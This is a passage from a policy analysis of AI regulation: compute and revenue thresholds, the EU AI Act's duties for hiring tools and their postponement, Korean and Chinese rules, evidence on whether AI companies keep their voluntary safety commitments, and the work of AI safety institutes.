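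A lower threshold would cover more efficient models, but also more harmless ones. The EU reduces this problem by letting a developer show that its model lacks the capabilities that cause systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025). The states do not allow this, which is one reason for them to keep a higher threshold.

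### Revenue, training cost and tested capability

The states use revenue to decide which frontier developers have the heaviest duties. Revenue is easy to check and fairly indicates who can afford a compliance department, but it is a poor measure of danger. A start-up could raise billions of dollars from investors, train one of the world's most capable models and sell nothing. It would not have to write a safety framework unless it belonged to a group of companies with enough revenue.

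The laws also use revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company that earned $400 million in 2026 and earns $10 billion in 2027 will count as small until the end of 2027. AI companies can grow that fast. A law based on current revenue or money raised from investors would cover a new leader sooner.

New York's original RAISE Act covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute to train, according to MultiState. At the chip speed in the Commission's example, 10^26 operations take about 57 million hours of chip time. If an hour costs $2, an assumed price, training costs about $114 million and the model meets both conditions. If the price falls to $1, the same model costs $57 million and is not covered. A fixed cost threshold therefore exempts larger models as chips get cheaper, and New York dropped it when it adopted California's definition.

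A threshold based on tested capability is closest to what legislators care about. A law could cover any model that gives a novice expert-level help with a biological weapon, however little it cost to train, and exempt large models that are harmless. The federal testing scheme in Executive Order 14409 already takes a similar approach to hacking, where officials use a classified benchmark to decide which models qualify.

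But a developer can't test a model before training it, so it would not know in advance whether the law applied. Testers may also miss an ability that a determined user later brings out with better instructions or extra software. Someone has to choose the tests, keep them secret and replace them once most models pass.

The EU combines the two methods. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations has systemic risk, and the Commission can also designate a model below that line with equivalent capabilities or impact. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General-Purpose AI Obligations* lists some of the factors the Commission considers, including the size of the model and its training data. This design is better for models that become highly capable with less training compute, provided the Commission identifies them in time.

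But the Act's capability standard is flawed because it compares a model with the most advanced ones, which keep improving. A model that could help someone make a dangerous virus in 2026 can still do so in 2028, even if it is far behind the frontier by then. To cover that danger, legislators would need to add a fixed test of what a model can do.

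## How do broad AI laws govern high-risk uses?

The EU AI Act regulates AI in hiring, among other uses. Suppose a software company sells a tool that reads job applications, compares them with the job description and ranks the applicants. A retailer buys it to decide whom to interview. The Act calls the software company the provider and the retailer the deployer, and it places most of the duties on the provider.

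Neither company has to comply yet. The duties for hiring tools were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027.

### Is the tool high-risk?

According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), a system can be high-risk either because it is a safety component of a product that the EU already regulates, such as a medical device, or because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act. The list includes systems intended "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates" (artificialintelligenceact.eu).

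A listed system escapes the high-risk rules if it performs only a narrow or preparatory task and doesn't materially influence a decision about someone. The European Commission's *Employment*, a set of worked examples, exempts software that schedules interviews or confirms an applicant's bar membership. A ranking tool isn't exempt, even if recruiters can override it, because its scores are a primary input to their decision. Having someone approve each result doesn't change this. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* notes that under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement alone doesn't alter the classification.

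The Commission exempts a tool that organises CVs in a searchable database, but treats one that searches databases and produces a shortlist as high-risk. An exempt product may therefore become high-risk if its vendor adds a button that puts the best matches first. The Act can also apply to companies outside the EU. According to Faegre Drinker, another law firm, an American company that uses a recruitment tool to assess candidates based in the EU may be directly subject to it.

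### From risk assessment to sale

The provider must identify how the tool could harm people, reduce those risks, and keep doing both for as long as the tool is in use. In testing, the provider might find that the tool gives low scores to people with employment gaps. Many of them will be women who took time off to raise children, so the provider might remove these gaps from the scoring and test the tool again.

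The provider must also check that its data are relevant and representative, and examine them for bias. If the tool learned from the past decisions of managers who mostly hired men, it may rank men higher. To detect other biases, the provider may need data on applicants' ethnicity or disabilities, which data protection law restricts. The Omnibus lets providers use such data if no other data will do, as long as they protect the data and delete them after correcting the bias.

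The Act doesn't specify how large a difference between groups is acceptable. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women are qualified. The tool shortlists 60 per cent of the qualified applicants of each sex and nobody else, so it picks 30 men and 18 women. Qualified men and women have the same chance, which is one reasonable definition of fairness. But women overall are only 0.6 times as likely as men to be shortlisted. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8, as a rule of thumb, as a sign of possible discrimination, and the tool would have to pick 24 women to reach 0.8. The provider must choose between these measures until there is a technical standard with more guidance.

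The provider then describes the tool's design, data and tests in a technical file, builds in automatic logs, and writes instructions for the retailer. Small and mid-sized companies may use a simplified form for the file. The provider must also design the tool so that a person can understand its limits and reject its results. The retailer has to assign this oversight to someone with suitable training and authority, but that person also needs time. A recruiter with 500 applications and one hour has about seven seconds for each, and will probably accept the ranking.

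Before selling the tool, the provider carries out a conformity assessment, a formal check that the tool meets the Act's requirements. Among the uses listed in the annex, only biometric systems, such as facial recognition, can require an outside assessor, so the provider of a hiring tool does its own assessment. It then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the tool in an EU database. A provider that considers its tool exempt must also register it, though the Omnibus reduced the information required.

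Self-assessment is weak protection against a careless provider, because no independent party examines the tool before it affects applicants. But it does create evidence that can be used later. If applicants complain, a national authority can demand the technical file and compare the provider's tests with the tool's actual results.

The retailer must monitor the tool, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell applicants that it uses the tool. A rejected applicant can ask for an explanation of the tool's role in the decision. A public body would also have to assess the effects on fundamental rights before using the tool, but most private employers would not. The Commission is inviting comments on a draft template for these assessments until 15 January 2027 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

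The maximum fine for breaching these duties is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to *Is Employment AI High-Risk Under EU AI Act?* by the compliance company Glacis. Developers of models with systemic risk face the same maximum. For small companies the lower figure applies, and the Omnibus extended this rule to somewhat larger companies, which it calls small mid-caps. A small mid-cap with €100 million in turnover could be fined at most €3 million, compared with €15 million under the original Act.

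### Late standards and the Digital Omnibus

The Act states its requirements in general terms and relies on harmonised standards for the technical detail. The Commission asks two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards. Once a standard's reference is published in the EU's Official Journal, a system that meets the standard is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers.

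The presumption changes who has to make the case. If a national authority suspects that the hiring tool's data were poor, but the provider followed the standard on data, the authority must show why the tool still breaks the law. A provider that used its own method must persuade the authority that the method was good enough. Companies don't have to follow the standards, but most will probably prefer to, because a procedure set out in a standard is easier to defend than one they devised themselves.

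The standards are more than a year late. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the Commission requested them in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first standard appeared in October 2026 and covers quality management, meaning a company's procedures for things like approving changes and handling complaints. The rest, including those on data and human oversight, were still in development.

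More than 110 European businesses lobbied for a two-year pause, largely because they lacked standards and guidance, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. The Commission had missed a February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems are high-risk. It proposed linking the start of the high-risk duties to the arrival of standards and other tools. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead, hoping to make the law more predictable. They adopted the Omnibus in June, and it took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline for hiring tools.

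| Rules | Original start | Start under the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | Not in the original Act | 2 December 2026 |
| Listed high-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 |

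Fixed dates help companies plan, but they don't speed up the standards. If CEN and CENELEC are late again, the Commission can write its own "common specifications", which give the same presumption of conformity. Otherwise providers will have to comply without either or persuade legislators to grant another delay, which is easier to imagine after the first. Companies now have less than a year left, and Lewis Silkin advised them in May to start work at once because auditing systems, managing risks and preparing documents could take up most of the extra time.

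The postponement also exempts more tools from the duties altogether. If a provider sells the first copy of its hiring tool before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same tool to private employers without complying, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A retailer could buy a tool in 2030 that has never had to meet the high-risk requirements. Providers often update software, so many older tools will eventually lose this exemption. But the rule gives providers a reason to postpone major improvements, including some that might make their tools fairer.

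### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The hiring tool may run on a general-purpose model from another company, such as OpenAI or Mistral. That company has had its own duties under the Act since August 2025. It must document the model's capabilities and limits for the tool's provider, and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Developers of the most capable models must also manage systemic risks.

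No harmonised standards exist for these duties, and the Commission had not requested any by October 2026. Developers can instead follow a voluntary code of practice, which 13 independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign the code can show compliance by following it, which involves less paperwork and gives them more legal certainty than other methods.

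The Code has less legal weight than a harmonised standard because it doesn't create a presumption of conformity. The Omnibus confirms this and describes the legal effect of such codes as "limited". In practice, a company that signs knows what the Commission will look for. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories also expected less scrutiny and smaller fines.

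About 26 companies were among the first to sign, according to Kroet (2025). By September 2026 the Commission listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Leading Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and considered other parts of the Code harmful to innovation, according to The Standard's *Musks xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*. xAI must therefore show in another way that it complies with the rules on transparency and copyright.

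Meta refused to sign the Code at all. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created "legal uncertainties for model developers" and went far beyond the Act, as Euronews (2025) reported. The Code is voluntary, so Meta can comply with the Act in another way, though it must still comply. If the Code were compulsory, the second objection would be serious, because experts would have added duties that legislators had not approved. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. The Commission can't do that, but companies that don't sign have to defend their own methods to a regulator, which puts pressure on them.

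That pressure increased on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Act therefore already allows fines for the developer of the model behind a hiring tool, but not yet for the tool's provider if it breaks the high-risk rules.

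### Cost, vagueness and industry influence

Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the Omnibus only postponed the problem. According to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*, the trade groups CCIA and DIGITALEUROPE also wanted more simplification, whereas the consumer organisation BEUC thought the changes weakened key protections. Both complaints are plausible, because applicants have to wait longer for protection and providers will still face most of the original requirements afterwards.

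Fixed compliance costs burden small providers of high-risk tools most, as they do small frontier developers. The simplified form and lower fines help, but small providers must still test their tools. Supporters of the Act can reply that an error in a widely used tool affects far more people than one biased manager does, and that rejected applicants rarely learn enough to sue. That is a stronger argument for requiring testing and records than for imposing every administrative duty in the Act.

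The Act is also vague about what counts as enough to comply. For example, it requires data to be "sufficiently representative" without giving a number. Some vagueness is unavoidable in a law that covers hiring, exams and credit, because representative data mean something different in each. Lawmakers expected standards to fill the gap, which is reasonable if the standards are ready before the duties apply. Until they are ready, two careful providers can reach different conclusions about whether the same tool complies.

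Critics of the standards object that employees of large companies do much of the drafting. These companies can afford to send engineers to meetings for years, while charities and trade unions often can't. Choosing between the two measures of fairness in the hiring example is as much a political decision as a technical one, so this imbalance matters more there than it would for a file format. Companies that help write the standards may also have little reason to hurry if delay postpones their duties, though there is no evidence that anyone deliberately slowed the work down.

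Defenders reply that engineers know what is feasible, that the EU funds consumer and worker representatives to take part, and that the Commission can reject a poor standard. Authorities can also overturn the presumption of compliance if a tool meets the standard but still breaks the law. These safeguards work best when officials have enough expertise to disagree with the drafters. Legislators could reduce the problem by making the most important value judgements themselves, such as how to measure discrimination in hiring, and leaving the test methods to engineers.

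### South Korea's high-impact AI

South Korea's AI Basic Act has a similar category called high-impact AI, which includes hiring and loan decisions. The supplier of a ranking tool must plan how to manage the tool's risks, explain the main reasons for its results as far as technically possible, arrange human supervision and keep records. If the supplier isn't sure whether its tool is high-impact, it can ask the science ministry to confirm. In the EU, the provider makes that judgement itself and risks a fine if it is wrong.

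Human involvement can matter more in South Korea than in the EU. Under the ministry's guidance, a tool may fall outside the high-impact category if a person makes the final decision. This spares suppliers some work, but it could exclude the ranking tool even if recruiters accept nearly all of its suggestions. The EU's approach is better here, because a tired recruiter's approval does little to protect applicants whom the tool has ranked far down the list.

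Korean suppliers have had these duties since January 2026, but the grace period rules out fines until at least January 2027. They may then face small fines almost a year before European providers of hiring tools have any high-risk duties.

### China's rules for particular services

China regulates AI through separate binding rules rather than a single law like the EU's. These rules cover recommendation algorithms (2022), synthetic media such as deepfakes (2023), and generative AI services (later in 2023). Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content. Services that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, a process that works much like licensing for public chatbots.

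A tool that ranks applicants for one employer is unlikely to need such a filing, but China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 covers automated decisions about people. The employer must assess the risks to applicants' personal data before using the tool, and must treat applicants fairly. Applicants can demand an explanation of an automated decision that significantly affects them, and can reject the decision if no human was involved in making it. Fines for serious violations can reach 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5 per cent of the previous year's turnover, so the limit for a large company can be higher than under the EU AI Act.

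Separate rules for different AI services let the Chinese government act quickly on a new service, and a company that offers only one kind of service has less law to read. But a harmful use may not be covered by any of the rules. The rules also serve political aims. Generative AI services must uphold "core socialist values", and censoring chatbots for this purpose does not make hiring fairer.

China has binding rules for everyday AI services but relies mostly on soft law for catastrophic risks. A national standards committee published a voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and updated it a year later. The framework covers dangers such as help with weapons and loss of human control, but sets no fines. California's SB 53, by contrast, makes developers legally responsible for managing catastrophic risks. The Chinese framework may still have more influence than a Western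 pledge, because developers need the internet regulator's approval for their public chatbots and have good reason not to displease the government.

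## Do companies keep voluntary commitments, and does binding law do better?

Companies have kept many of their voluntary commitments on AI safety. They have done worst on security, where outsiders can see the least. The leading developers have also weakened some of their most important promises. Binding AI laws are so new that there is little evidence of whether companies obey them.

### What the companies promised

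In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They agreed to test their models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, share information about risks, reward outsiders who report flaws, and protect their model weights (parameters) from theft. They also promised to help people identify AI-generated audio and images, report what their models can and can't do, research risks to society, and build AI that helps with problems such as climate change. The commitments covered only models more powerful than those already released.

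The next set of promises dealt more directly with extreme risks. Sixteen companies initially joined the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and four joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, held in France in February 2025.

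*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the main terms. A company must set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" and explain what it will do if a model reaches one. It also commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it can't bring the risk back below the threshold. The promise is demanding, but each company chooses its own thresholds.

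### Scores for the White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani scored all 16 companies that signed the White House commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on their wording. For example, they divided the promise to protect model weights into three parts: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access.

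A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76 per cent, and the whole team discussed the rest.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Apple came last with 13 per cent. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI safety. They averaged 74 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the other ten companies.

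Scores also varied widely between commitments, as these four show:

| Commitment | Average score | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Identify AI-generated audio and images | 92% | Companies that make no such media got the points anyway; the eight that do averaged 84% |
| Share information about risks | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
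| Protect model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero and none got full marks |

The paper also gives 22.9 per cent for model weights in one place, but the individual companies' scores average 17.

Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also advertises the models. Security costs money, and customers can't see most of it. A company loses little reputation if nobody can tell that it broke a commitment, so the low score for security is roughly what the earlier model of compliance predicts.

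However, a zero means only that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence, and a company may protect its model weights well without describing its defences to potential thieves. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to report anything publicly. Some signatories also develop few models of their own, so they had little to protect. But secrecy only partly excuses the zeros, because at least one company publicly met each of the three security indicators.

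Other scores are probably too generous. The researchers gave credit for a helpful step even if the company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

The scores also can't show what the commitments changed. OpenAI might have done most of those 25 things without promising anything to the White House. The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent and the next eight averaged 45, and the researchers suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the first group's higher scores partly reflect how those companies already worked.

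### The Seoul commitments

The promise to publish a safety framework is the easiest of the Seoul commitments to check. Eight of the twenty companies had not kept it by November 2025, nine months after the deadline. The eight included all three Chinese signatories, MiniMax, 01.AI and Zhipu (now Z.ai). The number of companies with a framework was still twelve in September 2026, when Zhu (2026) collected every public version for *Silent Revision*.

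The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine leading developers. Seven signed the Seoul commitments, and all of those except Mistral and Z.ai have published a safety framework. Alibaba and DeepSeek neither signed nor published one. The signatories were therefore more likely to publish, but signing may not be the reason. Anthropic had published its policy eight months before the Seoul summit, so signing required little new work from it.

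Publishing a framework is also an easy standard to meet. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that copied the best commitment on each criterion from its competitors would score 54 per cent, so most companies could improve considerably without devising new commitments.

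Low scores don't prove that companies broke their commitments, since the Seoul commitments never required them to meet the standards of a nuclear plant. The more serious finding is that every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without saying how they would measure severity. A company with such a vague threshold can keep its promise not to deploy a dangerous model simply by deciding that its model falls below the threshold.

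### Companies loosen their own frameworks

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, as part of a wider trend. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if a model comes close to the company's limits. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have a durable alternative.

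The institute isn't a neutral judge. It wants much stricter control of advanced AI, and one of its 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence. But readers can check the retreat for themselves, because Stelling and colleagues quote the old and new wording side by side:

| Company and revision | Earlier commitment | Later commitment |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, February to August 2025 | Outside experts will test its safeguards | It "may" give outside experts unredacted versions of its publications |
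| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 to 3.0 | A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, with a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example | The same threshold without a number |
| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 to 3.0 | No provision about competitors | It may justify a release by how little risk it adds to that from competitors' models |

Anthropic published a long explanation when it dropped its promise to pause. Zhu found that xAI published no account of any of its four revisions.

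Zhu also measured how often companies are open about such changes. He traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions and marked each one as kept, strengthened, weakened, removed, moved elsewhere or new. He then checked whether people who read only the company's own summary of the revision would learn about each important change. Companies clearly identified about 36 per cent of the important changes, mentioned 34 per cent only in general terms, and left out 30 per cent. Three-quarters of the changes he traced weakened or removed a commitment. Companies did not clearly identify 70 per cent of the changes that weakened commitments, compared with 52 per cent of those that strengthened them.

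These figures depend on many judgements. If a revision made a commitment stricter in one way and looser in another, Zhu's rules counted it as weaker, which raises the number of weakened commitments. A Claude model did the first round of coding, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies he studied. Zhu reviewed 244 of the 710 results individually, but nobody else coded them independently, so the exact percentages may change if others repeat the work. A bias in the rules is unlikely to explain the whole imbalance between weaker and stronger commitments, and Stelling and colleagues found a change in the same direction at the two companies they followed.

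Companies can have good reasons for a revision, such as finding that a test was useless or that they set a threshold in the wrong place. A revision made because of competition is harder to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, because the promise not to deploy has no exception for a company whose rivals are less careful. The company could reply that it is only redefining its own thresholds, and no outside body has the authority to reject that answer.

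### Which voluntary programmes work

Most AI soft law does not publicly mention any enforcement mechanism. Only about 30 per cent of the 634 programmes in Gutierrez and Marchant's survey did so, and Marchant told the Carnegie Council, an American ethics organisation, that these mechanisms are not equally effective. The survey did not measure compliance, so it does not show whether programmes with a mechanism worked better than those without one.

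The two researchers also commissioned histories of soft law in nanotechnology, the life sciences and information technology, which Marchant summed up as "a really mixed record". Gutierrez said the successful programmes relied on one of three incentives. Some companies expected a law if they ignored the government's guidance, some industries acted first to avoid legislation, and some programmes benefited companies directly, for instance by improving their reputation or protecting them from lawsuits.

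By 2026, companies had little incentive to keep the Seoul pledge to stop development. A leading developer that stopped would have lost far more than it gained in reputation. The American president opposed legislation, and Britain, which hosted the first AI safety summit, had still not introduced the law its government had promised.

### Responsible Care

Researchers have studied voluntary programmes in the chemical industry for much longer. In 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. The trade association for American chemical manufacturers responded with a programme called Responsible Care. Members had to adopt codes of practice on matters such as pollution and plant safety. The association did not punish companies that ignored the codes, and in the early years it did not require outside inspections.

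Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in a 2000 study in the *Academy of Management Journal*. They took emissions data for 1987 to 1996 from a federal register, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and adjusted for the size and industry of each facility. They compared members with chemical companies that had not joined. Dirtier companies were more likely to be members. After joining, members improved no faster than non-members, and the estimates suggest that they improved more slowly.

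This study is stronger than the research on AI pledges because it compares members with non-members. Suppose, with invented figures, that members cut their emissions from 100 to 80 while similar non-members cut theirs from 100 to 75. The association could truthfully advertise a 20 per cent reduction, although its programme had no visible effect.

A later study found an even worse result. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated in 2013 that participation had raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 per cent relative to comparable plants between 1988 and 2001. Companies may have used membership as a substitute for cleaner production, though neither study can prove that motive.

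Responsible Care is a reasonable warning for AI, but the two industries differ. A small chemical firm could go unnoticed among more than a hundred members, whereas journalists and rivals closely watch each of the few frontier developers. Newer AI pledges also include outside checks, such as the auditors that six companies accepted in the Joint Commitment of September 2026, as Duball reported. But chemical emissions are much easier to measure than the risk from an AI model. Researchers could test the chemical industry's promises only because a binding law made facilities report their emissions, whether or not they had joined the programme.

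### The first year of binding AI law

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so it offers less than a year of evidence. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment report of November 2026, calls the law a critical first step and is mainly a guide to implementing it. Officials still have to settle basic questions, including which companies the policy should cover, how detailed their frameworks must be and how to sort incident reports. The report also says that California needs more capacity to evaluate models and must ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

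Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines in Europe and the United States approached, according to the Future of Life Institute. Its reviewers thought some frameworks still lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits and clear rules on who decides. The timing suggests that the law had an effect, but several of these companies were revising their frameworks before any law required it.

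Anthropic has both a voluntary policy and a separate framework for its legal duties, which allows an unusually direct comparison. It published four versions of the legal framework between December 2025 and July 2026, each with a list of changes. But as Zhu points out, it has withdrawn the three earlier texts from its website, so readers can't check the lists against them. Anthropic has published a marked-up copy of every revision to its voluntary policy since version 2.2, so outsiders can follow changes to that policy more easily than changes to the legal framework. SB 53 requires a company to justify a material change, but not to list every commitment it altered.

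Binding law does better than voluntary commitments on incident reporting, at least as written. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2026 that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body about serious incidents. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required it to report critical safety incidents to California, whatever its own policy says. However, at least one of OpenAI's incidents fell outside the law's definition of a critical safety incident.

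Enforcement in Europe and South Korea reveals even less, because the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since August 2026 and South Korea's grace period has not ended. An absence of fines at this stage is weak evidence that companies are obeying the rules, since officials may not have finished investigating.

New York City's law on hiring tools has been in force longer, and it shows that companies may not follow binding rules either. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools have had to publish the results of an independent bias audit. In *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues report that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires for applicants. Most of the missing reports may not have been violations, because the law covers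 only tools that play a large part in a decision, and each employer judges whether its tool does. Outside investigators therefore can't tell whether an employer without a report is breaking the law or isn't covered by it.

Disclosure can also expose a company to other legal risks. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish information about their training data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that a developer may rationally ignore such a duty if the penalty is smaller than what it could lose in a copyright or privacy case based on the information. The paper also finds it unclear which American public bodies would enforce data transparency, though private plaintiffs might be able to sue under California's unfair competition law.

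Binding rules have a better reputation where an agency has long experience and strong powers. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* gives its highest rating for accountability to the US Food and Drug Administration's oversight of medical devices that use AI. The agency had authorised more than 1,250 of these devices by early 2025. It reviews evidence before a device is sold, collects fault reports in a public database, and can order a recall. The rating is one analyst's judgement of how the system works, and it doesn't measure how many patients the rules have protected. Most of the devices do one narrow task, such as reading scans, which makes them far easier to assess than a frontier model.

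### What regulation costs

The best-known estimate of a digital law's negative effects comes from *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, a 2022 working paper by Rebecca Janssen and three co-authors. The paper examines the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, using data on 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. It found that the law led about a third of the available apps to leave the store, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following months.

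The researchers then used an economic model to estimate that the law reduced the long-term benefit consumers get from apps by about a third, mainly because some of the apps that developers never launched would have become popular. Developers can rarely predict which of their products will succeed, so a rule that discourages many small attempts also prevents a few valuable ones.

The study is good evidence that a broad law can discourage small developers. It doesn't show that the GDPR was a mistake, because the researchers did not put a value on the privacy people gained. Some of the apps that left may have collected data their users would not have wanted to share. The law also reached nearly every app with European users at once, leaving few similar apps unaffected for comparison. Other changes in the app store may therefore account for part of the decline.

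The app study's result is more relevant to the EU AI Act than to SB 53. Thousands of small software companies may sell hiring or credit tools in Europe, and the Act could discourage them much as the GDPR discouraged app developers. SB 53 places its heaviest duties on large companies, few of which would abandon a frontier model to avoid writing a safety framework. Critics who cite the study against SB 53 therefore need a separate argument that the law would affect small firms, for example by discouraging them from growing past the revenue threshold.

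### Fair comparisons and missing evidence

Comparing the 53 per cent average for the White House commitments with the absence of known penalties under SB 53 is not a fair way to judge whether companies obey the law more often than they keep voluntary commitments. Researchers calculated the 53 per cent figure after looking for evidence on every promise, and nobody has published a similar score for SB 53. Such a score would be fairly easy to produce. Researchers could turn the ten subjects that a framework must cover into indicators, apply them to each large developer, and then score the same companies' frameworks from before 2026 to see what had changed.

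The comparison would also be unfair to binding law. Companies had 17 months to act on the first White House commitments before the researchers stopped collecting evidence, and regulators have had less time to enforce any of the frontier laws. A fair test would give the commitments and the laws the same amount of time and compare the same conduct, such as whether a company had outsiders test a model before release.

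Differences between the state laws, such as Illinois's audit requirement, will soon make better studies possible. But the same few companies sell their models in all three states and will probably follow the strictest rule everywhere, so researchers will struggle to find a similar developer that the laws don't affect. With so few companies, one unusual decision could also change a study's result.

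No study has measured what SB 53 costs the companies it covers, or whether it has led any of them to delay a model or add a safeguard. It is also unclear whether binding law weakens voluntary promises. A company that can be fined for breaking its own framework has a reason to promise less, and several leading developers loosened their pledges as the first laws approached. Competition could also explain why they did so, and existing research doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

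Nobody has shown that either pledges or laws have made an AI catastrophe less likely, and counting catastrophes won't provide an answer soon. Suppose a law cut the yearly chance of one from 2 per cent to 1 per cent (both figures are invented). That would be a large benefit, but ten years without a catastrophe would be likely either way, with a chance of 82 per cent without the law and 90 per cent with it. Researchers will have to use things they can count sooner, such as how many dangerous faults outside testers find before a release and how many of them the developer fixes.

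## What do AI safety institutes do?

Britain and at least ten other countries have AI safety institutes or similar bodies. Most are small technical teams that depend on developers' cooperation for early access to models.

### From a British taskforce to an international model

In April 2023 the British government announced a £100 million taskforce on the large models behind chatbots. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair in June, when the science and technology department had one AI researcher. By May 2024 his team had more than 30, according to the AI Security Institute (2024).

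Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street that year. He recalled that the pace of development "was surprising even to them", according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). In November 2023 he hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park and turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that governments needed to understand AI better to make effective policy on it. The institute's job was to provide that understanding, and ministers left any regulation to others.

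The United States announced its own institute the same month and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and voluntary standards. In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before release.

Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada followed in 2024, India and France in early 2025, and Australia in 2026. Britain often helped set up the newer bodies, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). The European Union gave similar work to its AI Office, which also enforces the AI Act.

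*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, a report by the American think tank IAPS, finds that the British, American and Japanese institutes all began with technical staff, a mandate confined to the safety of advanced AI, and no regulatory powers. This design probably helped the idea spread, because a government can create such a body without passing a law. A later government can change it just as easily, as happened to the American institute in 2025.

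### Testing, research and advice

Testing is the institutes' central task. The British institute concentrates on models likely to match or surpass the best existing ones, and tests them before and after release. Some of its tests measure what a model can do, such as break into a computer network. Others measure how hard it is to get past the safeguards meant to stop the model from helping criminals.

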